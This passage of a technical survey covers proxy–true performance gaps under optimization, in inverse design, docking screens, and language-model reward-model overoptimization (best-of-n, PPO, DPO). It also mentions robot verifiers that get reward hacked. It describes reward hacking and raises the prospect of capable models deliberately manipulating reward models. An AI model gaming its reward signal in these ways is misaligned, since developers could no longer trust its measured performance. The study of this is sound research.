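Ren, Padilla and Malof (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Inverse Models over time, and the Neural-Adjoint method*, introduced a measure of what extra solver checks are worth. They studied inverse design, which starts from a desired result, such as a reflection spectrum, and looks for a design that produces it. Several designs may produce the same result, so most methods use a random number to propose a different design each time. For each target, the researchers ran the simulator on T proposals and kept the smallest error:

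r_T = average over targets of the smallest re-simulation error among T proposals

The targets came from simulations of real designs, so a perfect answer always exists. r_T therefore measures how far the best proposal falls short of that answer, rather than the gap between predicted and true performance. It can't rise on average with the number of proposals, T, because an extra proposal never makes the best one worse. This means a falling curve isn't evidence that a surrogate is accurate. The useful information is how fast the curve falls and where it levels off.

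The study compared the neural adjoint with five existing methods on four tasks. Three were simple: aiming a projectile, inverting a two-variable wave function and positioning a robot arm. The fourth was to choose the radii and heights of four cylinders in a metamaterial, a structured material whose geometry determines which frequencies it reflects.

The neural adjoint method trains a network to imitate the simulator, then freezes the network and uses its gradients to adjust a design until the predicted result matches the target. It repeats the adjustment from random starting points to get 1,000 designs, ranks them by predicted error and sends the top T to the simulator. This is the shortlist example with n = 1,000, except that the gradient steps have already lowered every candidate's predicted error.

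Ren and colleagues found that this search often left the range of the training data, where the network wrongly predicted that designs would hit the target. They added a boundary loss, a penalty for each design variable x:

boundary loss = max(0, |x − μ| − R/2)

Here μ is the variable's average in the training data and R is its range. The penalty is zero inside the range and grows in proportion to the distance outside it.

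On the projectile task, the average squared error after 200 simulator checks per target was 1.39 without the boundary loss and 0.00000025 with it. This looks like an example of the flawed shortlist, since checking the 200 top-ranked designs doesn't help if they are all out of range. The 1.39 is an average over targets, though, so a few very large errors could account for most of it. On the robot arm task, the boundary loss cut the error only about ninefold, and the error was tiny with or without it.

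In a small demonstration, the search's success depended on how the network happened to extrapolate. Researchers fitted a network to a sine wave between −π and π, then searched for inputs that would give a chosen output. In one training run, the network predicted values near zero outside that range, and the search found correct answers. In another, it extrapolated in straight lines, and the search returned some out-of-range inputs with a predicted error of at most 0.1, while the overall re-simulation error was 0.7. With the boundary loss, the re-simulation error fell to 0.004, about the same as the network's fitting error.

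The boundary loss treats the training data as a box and the surrogate as equally reliable everywhere inside it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the loss may work less well if the data has a more complicated shape. A box around the optical chips or car codes in section 4 would include many useless designs.

### Rankings that change with T

The best method often depended on T, the number of proposals the simulator could check. The tandem network was the most accurate of the fast methods when T was small. But it learns to produce only one design for each target, so methods that propose varied designs overtook it as T grew. The neural adjoint was almost always the most accurate, though it took 46 seconds to produce 1,000 metamaterial designs and the others took about half a second or less.

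A follow-up, Ren, Mahendra and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Deep Learning Methods and Benchmarks for Artificial Electromagnetic Material Design*, used the same measure, with T from 1 to 200, on three tasks taken from published research on electromagnetic materials. One was a stack of graphene and silicon nitride layers with five adjustable thicknesses. Another was a spherical nanoparticle with eight shells, and the last was a metasurface with 14 parameters describing four elliptical resonators. The paper counts nine approaches, but its results table lists eight. These are the mean squared errors, in millionths:

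| Method | Stack, T = 1 | Stack, T = 200 | Shells, T = 1 | Shells, T = 200 | Metasurface, T = 1 | Metasurface, T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural adjoint | 1.2 | 0.58 | 3,600 | 1,580 | 1,160 | 300 |
| Genetic algorithm | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3,910 | 3,020 | 1,100 | 773 |
| Direct network | 0.64 | same | 6,120 | same | 17,200 | same |
| Tandem network | 4.4 | same | 7,130 | same | 1,660 | same |
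| Variational autoencoder | 1.9 | 0.25 | 10,900 | 1,910 | 6,420 | 1,390 |
| Mixture density network | 39.5 | 0.30 | 102,000 | 8,050 | 7,340 | 1,550 |
| Conditional invertible network | 9.4 | 0.38 | 90,300 | 10,300 | 7,450 | 1,730 |
| Invertible network | 1,300 | 1,290 | 10,800 | 9,360 | 9,080 | 9,050 |

The direct and tandem networks propose one design, so extra checks make no difference to them. The variational autoencoder, the mixture density network and the two invertible networks learn a distribution of designs for each target and draw from it.

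On the metasurface, the genetic algorithm was slightly ahead of the neural adjoint at T = 1 but had 2.6 times the adjoint's error at T = 200. On the stack, the mixture density network went from seventh place to second. Its proposals scatter widely around good designs, which is a weakness if the engineer can check only one but much less of a problem if the solver can discard the bad ones. A large T is useful only if the proposals differ, and the invertible network hardly improved, presumably because its proposals for a given target produce nearly the same result.

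The metasurface results are more informative than the stack results. Ren and colleagues found that each stack spectrum corresponds to essentially one design, so extra proposals only refine the same answer, and every method except the invertible network already had a tiny error. Taking the square root of the neural adjoint's error on the metasurface gives a typical error in absorptivity of 0.034 at T = 1 and 0.017 at T = 200.

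The metasurface "simulator" is itself a group of neural networks, trained on a much larger set of simulations. Its mean squared error against the original simulator is about 60 millionths. That is small compared with 300 millionths, but close to the neural adjoint's error of 67 millionths at T = 200 on the 2020 metamaterial task, which also used neural networks in place of the original simulator. The original simulator might therefore give a noticeably different result for those designs.

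Ren and colleagues argue that engineers can usually run many checks, because training the surrogate already takes thousands of simulations. For the metasurface, 200 checks would add 2.5% to the 8,000 training simulations. This argument is persuasive for an engineer with one target, but running 200 checks for each of 40 targets would double the number of simulations.

Some methods add candidates without adding checks of true performance. *Mixture Manifold Networks* (Spell, Ren and colleagues, 2022) trains several tandem-style networks that each propose a design, then uses the surrogate to choose the proposal whose predicted result is closest to the target. Adding networks raises n but leaves T at one, so any benefit from the extra variety comes with more selection on the surrogate's errors.

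### Billions of molecules and a few hundred tests

Drug discovery provides the clearest measurements for very large numbers of candidates. Docking software fits a model of each molecule into a protein's binding site and scores the fit. The score comes from approximate physics rather than a learned model, but it serves as the surrogate, and a laboratory binding test measures true performance. Docking scores and test results are in different units, so researchers can't calculate the gap directly. They can instead measure the hit rate, the share of tested molecules that bind.

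In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) studied what happens as these libraries grow. Suppliers now list molecules they haven't made but could make on request, which has raised the number readily available from 3.5 million to over 29 billion. The researchers docked hundreds of millions to more than a billion molecules against each of three receptors, then drew random subsets of 100,000 or more molecules to imitate smaller libraries.

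The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved by roughly the same amount each time the library grew tenfold. The best molecule's score improved faster, and its improvement accelerated. When Lyu and colleagues inspected the leading molecules, they found scoring errors. Some molecules were in strained shapes, and others had the wrong electric charges or an underestimated energy penalty for leaving water. In the screen of 1.3 billion molecules against the σ2 receptor, the software had placed hydrogen atoms wrongly in over 98% of the top 100. Such artifacts almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000.

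The theory of heavy-tailed errors in section 2 would predict this. If scores had an exponential tail, the top score would rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in n. A faster rise suggests a heavier tail. Engineers could use this as a warning that takes little effort to check, because drawing the curve requires only surrogate scores.

Lyu and colleagues give an example in which a laboratory can test only the 100 top-ranked molecules. If one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact that rises to the top, a library of one million contains 10 artifacts and a library of one billion contains 10,000. The laboratory would waste 10% of its tests with the smaller library and all of them with the larger one. Researchers are unlikely to catch such rare errors beforehand, because control tests on small sets of molecules will seldom include one and the kind of artifact varies between receptors.

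They suggest spreading the tests over lower ranks, with 20 molecules from the top 100, 20 from ranks 101 to 1,000, and so on down to rank 1,000,000. In their simulations of large libraries, this reduced the share of artifacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%. Little is lost by testing lower-ranked molecules if they are nearly as good. Earlier experiments on two of the receptors, with about 500 molecules each, suggest that they are, because the hit rate rose as docking scores improved and then levelled off. Past that point, a better score no longer means a better chance of binding, so a larger library can improve the predicted scores of the selected molecules without raising their hit rate.

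The study used docking scores as a stand-in for success and didn't measure hit rates at different library sizes. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) measured them for the enzyme β-lactamase. The hit rate was twice as high with a library of 1.7 billion molecules as with one of 99 million. The larger screen also found fifty times as many inhibitors, though it tested 35 times as many molecules (1,521 compared with 44). When the researchers drew smaller samples from the 1,521, the hit rate became stable only at several hundred molecules. The doubling therefore depends on a baseline of 44 molecules, which is far too few for a stable hit rate.

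Results for the CB2 cannabinoid receptor are less encouraging. Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026), in *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, ran three screens:

| Library size | Molecules tested | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 34 | 6 | 18% |
| 1.6 billion | 151 | 16 | 11% |
| 2.6 billion | 290 | 49 | 17% |

The overall hit rates for the smallest and largest libraries are practically equal. The abstract reports an improvement with the larger library, but this refers to molecules with high docking scores. The first hit rate comes from only 34 tests and could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 34%, so these data can't rule out a large change in either direction. The screens also differed in other ways. The middle one tried about a quarter as many positions and shapes for each molecule, and the largest used a different structure of the receptor.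 In all three, the researchers filtered and inspected the candidates before choosing which to test, and this may have removed many artifacts.

Rachman and colleagues also report that the largest library produced much stronger binders. Its best agonist (a molecule that activates the receptor) bound over 14 times as tightly as the best molecule from the smallest library. But they tested 290 molecules from the largest library and 34 from the smallest, and the best of 290 would tend to bind more tightly than the best of 34 even if both sets came from the same library. At least one of the 34 molecules and 10 of the 290 bound at a concentration of 1 micromolar or less, about 3% in each case. The stronger binders may therefore be due as much to testing more molecules (a larger T) as to searching a larger library (a larger n).

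The number of candidates will probably keep growing faster than the number of tests. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* puts the number of molecules available for purchase at close to 100 billion, with more than 4 trillion in collections that nobody has listed in full. Docking them all would take too long, so researchers are now adding learned surrogates for the docking software. In *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens*, classifiers trained on a million docked molecules predict which others will score well, using a statistical method that controls their error rate. The method controls errors in reproducing docking results, not errors in docking's predictions of binding, so even a classifier that reproduced the docking scores perfectly would rank the same artifacts at the top as docking does.

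## How does the gap grow when language models are optimized against a reward model?

Gao and colleagues could score as many outputs as they needed with their gold reward model, whereas a laboratory that screens a billion molecules can test only a few hundred of them. They could therefore follow the true score from the start of optimization until well past the point where it began to fall. Most later work on the subject builds on their curves.

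The policy, meaning the language model that writes the answers, was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that Gao and colleagues had already trained on answers written by people. In each training pair, they labeled the answer with the higher gold model score as the preferred one, so the labels contained no noise. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy in small steps. Most runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

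### Two curves for the true score

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the average gold score, set to zero at the start. Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and between proxies. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas for their fit to the data rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed another coefficient.

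The true score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the score is a²/(4b). (A figure caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). At that distance a − b·log d equals b, so the peak score is b·d.

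The curves fall at different rates after the peak. If u is the distance d divided by its value at the turning point, the true score as a fraction of its peak is u(2 − u) for best-of-n and u(1 − log u) for reinforcement learning:

| Distance, relative to the turning point | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
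| 3 | −300% | −30% |

In the reinforcement learning runs, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. According to the formula, a run that continues for 50% more steps than it needed to reach its peak gain still keeps 89% of that gain. Best-of-n has a steeper curve, but moving far along it takes an enormous number of extra candidates.

### An illustrative example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, and the proxy's predicted score is 1.25d.

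| Candidates n | d | Predicted score | True score | Gap | Gap as share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.48 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 39% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.38 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.04 | 1.25 | 1.79 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 3.58 | 1.22 | 2.36 | 66% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.95 | 1.16 | 2.79 | 71% |

The true score peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, but stays within 5% of that maximum from about 120 to 31,000 candidates. Over the same range, the gap more than doubles, from 1.2 to 2.6.

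If the predicted score is c·d for some constant c, subtracting the true score gives

gap = (c − a)·d + b·d²

Gao and colleagues interpret the first term as the regressional effect from section 2 and attribute the second mostly to the extremal effect. The second term is proportional to d², the KL divergence, which is close to log n for best-of-n. It therefore grows in proportion to log n, while the gap in the Gaussian model grew only with the square root of log n.

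### The gap itself has no good formula

The weakest part of this account is the formula's assumption that the proxy's score is proportional to d. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. The best-of-n scores look almost straight when plotted against d, but they bend enough that a straight line fits badly. Fitting the proxy scores with the formulas used for the gold scores underestimated them at higher KL for both methods, so a forecast of the gap based on those fits would tend to be too small. These scaling laws describe true performance, but they don't give a reliable equation for predicting the growth of the gap, which can be read from the measured curves.

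The formula for true performance under best-of-n passed a much stronger test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) before running the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and it predicted the new results well. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing data, though 60 times as many candidates increases d by only 30%. The extrapolation test for reinforcement learning was weaker because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

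A formula that fits well can still estimate the turning point poorly. If the coefficients for reinforcement learning are a = 1 and b = 0.4 (invented values), the true score peaks at a KL of 20 nats. If b is actually 0.36, the peak is at 35 nats. For best-of-n, the same 10% error in b moves the turning point by only 23% in KL, but in the earlier example this would raise the best number of candidates from about 1,400 to about 6,100.

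The curves are also averages over many questions, and a single question can look very different. Gao and colleagues show what best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| Candidates n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.25 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 | 1.23 |
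| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

For this riddle, the gap starts negative, becomes large and then shrinks, although the average curve is smooth. The gold model also scores the pothole higher than the sponge, the usual answer. By its scores, the search recovered after its mistake with the tornado, but a person marking the riddle would probably say that the search found the right answer at n = 10 and then lost it.

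### Reinforcement learning, best-of-n and larger policies

Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting policy than best-of-n can, because each update starts from the policy produced by the last one. Best-of-n always draws from the starting policy, so reaching a KL of 20 nats would take more than a billion candidates per question. KL is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods (see section 1).

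Gao and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling at the same proxy score. Early on, reinforcement learning had the larger gap, since it needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n. A larger early gap therefore didn't mean that a method would produce worse answers in the end.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster, contrary to expectation. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the initial policy, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same size. This held for both a small and a large proxy. The result suggests that the gap depends mainly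 on the proxy and on how far the policy has moved, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The KL distance, in nats, at which performance starts to fall for one model and training recipe may not apply to another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studied a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the policy for keeping its outputs varied. A model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely at KL values that caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion. Overoptimization also depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

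### Training without a separate reward model

Developers can also train a policy directly on pairs of answers, without first training a reward model. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It treats the policy as its own reward model, with an implicit reward for each answer:

implicit reward = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting policy)

Training raises the implicit reward of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. With a smaller constant β, the policy tends to move further from the reference model, as measured by KL divergence.

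In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained policies with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 comparisons and seven values of β. The true score was the share of a policy's summaries that GPT-4 preferred to those in the dataset.

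The win rate rose and then fell as KL increased for all three methods, though IPO was the least affected. In runs that allowed more KL, performance often peaked after the policy had seen only a quarter of the data, so even one full pass through the dataset would go past the peak. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar patterns with another model, Gemma 2 2B, on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers.

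The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but can't show which formula is right.

The gap is undefined here because implicit reward and win rate have different units. The implicit reward of the preferred answers also tends to fall during training, even while the win rate improves, unlike the proxy score in the earlier experiments, which rose. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy at identifying preferred answers did not predict the win rate.

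Policy size mattered more in direct training than in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. The smallest policy overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it. The two results are compatible because the policy in direct training is also the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that overoptimization can occur even without a search querying a reward model, because the comparisons leave out some possible answers. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison in which the first beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. If the starting policy finds all three equally likely, DPO's training objective depends only on the ratio of the first two probabilities, so it has the same value for probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 as for 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. Nothing in the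 data therefore stops the policy from nearly always giving the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

### Does the true score have to fall?

For best-of-n, the answer depends on how good the proxy's favourite answers really are. Let u be an answer's percentile by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and let r(u) be the average true score at that percentile. The winner's percentile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so differentiating the expected true score with respect to n gives

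growth in true score = ∫ r(u) × (1 + n·log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) use this condition in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* to find the best n, where the growth is zero. The factor 1 + n·log u is positive above the percentile e^(−1/n) and negative below it. At n = 100, this is the 99th percentile, so adding candidates helps only if answers in the top 1% by proxy score are truly better, with this weighting, than answers further down. The true score can fall even if the proxy ranks the other 99% perfectly.

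Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the true score either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Since the theorem allows steady improvement, the paper's claim that a rise and fall is inevitable is stronger than the theorem supports.

The theorem is also too broad, because it covers any bounded true score. Suppose answers have a true score of 1 between the 50th and 99th percentiles and above the 99.99th, and 0 elsewhere. The expected true score is then 0.49 for a single draw, 0.92 at n = 5, 0.08 at n = 300 and almost 1 at n = 100,000. It rises, falls and rises again, as it did for the flawed surrogate in section 2. The theorem's conclusion holds if r(u) changes direction at most once, which may be common. But a developer who finds one peak can't rule out another at a larger n without knowing how good the answers with higher surrogate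 scores are.

Average error also doesn't limit how much harm best-of-n can do as n grows. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a lower bound on the shortfall of best-of-n from the best policy. In the difficult case that the proof considers,

shortfall ≥ 0.17 × ε × √n

where ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error. The square root comes from errors on rare answers. An answer with probability 3/n turns up among n draws about 95% of the time. If all of the proxy's error is on that answer, its squared error times 3/n must equal ε², so the proxy can misjudge it by ε × √(n/3). With ε = 0.1, that is 0.58 at n = 100 and 5.8 at n = 10,000, if the scores can range that widely.

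Using fewer candidates avoids the rarest errors but may also miss the best answers. The theory therefore also considers coverage, which is how likely the starting policy is to produce good answers. If it produces an excellent answer once in 10,000 draws, a search needs roughly 10,000 candidates to find one and will also find errors that are equally rare.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove an upper bound on the shortfall that does not keep growing with n. It uses the proxy's largest error on any answer instead of its average error. As n goes to infinity, the bound becomes

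largest error × (√C₁ + √C₂)

Here C₁ is 1 divided by the probability that the starting policy gives an answer with the highest possible proxy score, and C₂ is the same for the true score. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound. If no prediction is off by more than e, the answer with the highest proxy score is at most 2e worse than the best answer, because the proxy can score the best answer up to e too low and the other up to e too high. C₁ and C₂ are at least 1, so the published bound is never lower than 2e. If each of these two answers has a probability of one in 10,000, the published bound is 100 times higher.

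The two results are compatible because the first assumes a limit only on the average error, while the second depends on the largest error. Developers can estimate the average error from test examples, but they can't check every possible answer to find the largest.

### Does the decline reappear in newer experiments?

Optimizing against a reward model can lower the true score, at least for small open models with weak proxies. Khalaf and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and proxies of only 44 million parameters. Their gold model was AlpacaRM, which other researchers had trained on human preferences. With 12,600 answers per prompt, the true score rose and then fell in some runs. In others, the proxy's rankings conflicted with the gold model's from the start, so any selection lowered the true score. The published examples include runs in which the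 researchers deliberately corrupted 25% of the training labels, which made the proxies less accurate.

Aminian and colleagues used a newer policy, OLMo 2 1B, with two existing reward models, and had another language model judge the answers. Performance fell at large n with the weaker reward model, Beaver 7B, which they contrast with the stronger ArmoRM 8B. The two reward models are similar in size, so the decline isn't limited to very small proxies. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that the true score rises and then falls under ordinary best-of-n.

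Aouad and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment in 2026. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 billion to 4 billion, and the policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. They then fitted a scaling law to how this maximum grows with the amount of training data. The law doesn't test whether the gold score falls after its maximum, since a curve that never falls also has a highest point.

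Their data also cast doubt on the Gaussian model. For each of four prompts chosen without looking at the scores, the gold scores had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. If exceptionally good answers are rarer than a Gaussian distribution implies, a very high proxy score is more likely to be an error.

These experiments apply no more optimization pressure than the original ones from 2022. For best-of-n, 8,192 answers correspond to about 8.0 nats and 12,600 to about 8.4, compared with 10 in the original experiments. The policies are also far less capable than the leading models of 2026. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might break down once models can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which their own models were too weak to do. So a smooth curve measured on a small policy is weak evidence about how a much more capable one would behave.

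As in the DNA searches in section 3, the measured gap leaves out any errors that the gold model and the proxies share. Gao and colleagues used the same architecture for both, and they note that correlation between reward models could keep their results from carrying over to real use. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from different model families, which should reduce shared errors, but the proxies still learned from the gold model's labels and so would tend to copy its mistakes. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarization experiments, by contrast, GPT-4 judged the summaries but didn't label the training data, so some of the fall in win rate could reflect differences between GPT-4's judgments and the labellers' preferences.

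In robot control, researchers can check performance more directly by observing whether the robot completed its task. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into actions. A learned verifier scores n candidate actions for safety and progress on the task, and the robot executes the highest-scoring one. As n grew, the search increasingly selected actions whose scores were too optimistic. The study counts a run as successful only if the robot finishes the task without violating a safety constraint, so errors shared between two reward models can't hide the gap.

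## Do more data, larger models and better test accuracy slow the growth of the gap?

Developers can try to shrink the gap by training the surrogate on more data or making it larger, and they usually judge the result by held-out error. In the Gaussian example of section 2, if the error's standard deviation is halved, a search has to score roughly 10³² candidates to produce the gap that 1,000 candidates produced before. But that calculation assumes that all errors shrink by the same factor, and extra data may do little to reduce the errors on the rare designs that the surrogate overestimates most.

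### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Gao and colleagues compared the proxies described in section 1, which differ in size but learned from the same comparisons. Larger proxies led to higher true scores. The coefficients a and b in the fitted curves changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak true score for a proxy of a given size. In reinforcement learning, one value of a fitted every proxy, and only b, which bends the curve downwards, fell as the proxies grew. (They left out two even smaller proxies, which barely beat chance and didn't follow the trend.)

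A modest decrease in b greatly delays the point where the true score starts to fall. In section 6's invented example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true score peaks at 1.8, at 20 nats. With b = 0.3, it peaks at 3.1, at 106 nats. At 20 nats, the true score with b = 0.3 is 2.5, so if both proxies predict the same score there, the gap is about 0.7 smaller than with b = 0.4.

More comparisons gave higher true scores and less overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the coefficients change with dataset size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them gained little. Above that threshold, larger proxies improved faster, but they didn't need much less data to start improving. Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts some of their other internal findings.

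Proxies trained on small datasets did worse because they saw too few distinct comparisons, not because they had too few training steps. Going through the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't change the true score, while using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

Gao and colleagues expected two proxies with the same held-out error to be equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that error through a larger model or more data. They compared held-out error with the true score at n = 1,000 and report only weak support for this. All their proxies shared an architecture and learned from the same kind of data, so held-out error should have been about as informative as it can be.

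### How much true reward a dataset can support

Aouad and colleagues proposed the missing rule for data in 2026. If a developer has M comparisons and keeps the policy within K nats of the initial one, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

They derive this from a simple model. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The pairs for comparison are chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The initial policy doesn't depend on the rewards either, so it gets the average reward, and the gain is how much more a better-informed policy gets.

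The limit from K is the bound mentioned in section 2, and it follows from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, its average under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the initial policy. Let f be t times an answer's reward above the average, for any positive t. Rewards are normal under the initial policy, so the logarithm equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

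gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

M limits the gain because M comparisons include at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Rewards are independent, so the comparisons give no information about any other answer, and choosing one of those gains nothing on average. No policy can therefore do better than picking the best of the 2pM relevant answers using their exact rewards, or picking an answer outside the comparisons if all of them are below average. The argument Section 2 used to bound the highest of n normal draws then gives gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The smaller of the two limits applies.

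Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to this limit by using all M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers. This ranks the answers completely, and the policy picks the best relevant one. The logarithm of √(2M) is half the logarithm of 2M, so for large datasets the resulting gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of at most about 1.4. With noisy labels, ranking answers by their share of wins also works, given enough data.

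The law implies steeply diminishing returns:

| Comparisons M | log M | √log M | Increase over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.63 | |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 3.03 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 3.39 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 3.72 | 10% |

Doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by 2.3 nats, which is equivalent to using about ten times as many best-of-n candidates.

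The theory is too loose to determine where that budget should start. With 8,192 candidates, K is 8.0 nats. If p = 1, the upper limit stops depending on the amount of data at about 1,500 comparisons, while the gain from comparing every pair keeps growing until about 4.5 million comparisons. The true crossover could be anywhere between these two numbers, and p is unknown in practice.

### The experiment behind the law

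To test the law in the experiment introduced in Section 6, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, formed 300 pairs per prompt and labelled them with the gold model. They then trained proxies of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and recorded the highest average true reward that each proxy reached on new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

They fitted these peaks with a constant plus a multiple of a function of M. The table gives the share of variance that each of four functions explains. "Tilting" replaces best-of-n with the idealized target of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, which they computed by reweighting the sampled answers.

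| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, though, it can't distinguish √log M from log M, and log M fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. The two are hard to tell apart because √log M is almost a straight line in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, departing from one by only about 4% of its total rise. With noiseless labels, √log M fit better by a statistically significant margin for both larger proxies, but with noisy labels it didn't for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy under tilting.

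The two forms predict different results for larger datasets. Under log M, each tenfold increase in data adds the same amount of true reward, while under √log M each increase adds less than the one before.

Aouad and colleagues trained each proxy for one pass over its data in batches of 600 comparisons, so proxies received between one update on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. Some of the improvement could therefore come from longer training, although Gao and colleagues' test with repeated data suggests that new information matters more than extra training. Larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, so a developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might see a different curve.

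The test prompts were also new, so the candidate answers had never appeared in a comparison. Under the model's independence assumption, the data would contain no information about these answers and the gain would be zero. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well comparisons generalize between prompts, but that generalization comes from the network, which the model leaves out. The good fit therefore supports the formula more than the explanation.

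More importantly, the law describes only the highest true reward, not the gap. In the proof that a developer can get close to the limit, the proxy's score for each answer is the average true reward given the data. Such a proxy has an average gap of exactly zero under any amount of optimization, so the law would hold even with no gap on average. Aouad and colleagues plotted proxy and true scores together for four dataset sizes, but they scaled each proxy's scores by that proxy's own standard deviation, so subtracting one curve from the other doesn't give the gap in units of true reward.

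### Test accuracy as a predictor

Two surrogates can have the same mean squared error and lead a search to different designs. Suppose one overestimates a mediocre design by 10 points, the other underestimates it by 10, and both are exact everywhere else. A search using the first surrogate picks the mediocre design if the extra 10 points put it above all the others, while a search using the second picks the best design.

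Ma and Zhao (2026) prove general versions of this in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* A surrogate can explain nearly all the variance in true performance (an R² close to 1) and still rank the worst design first, while one with a very negative R² can rank the best design first. Because these cases are constructed, they show that such mismatches are possible but not how common they are.

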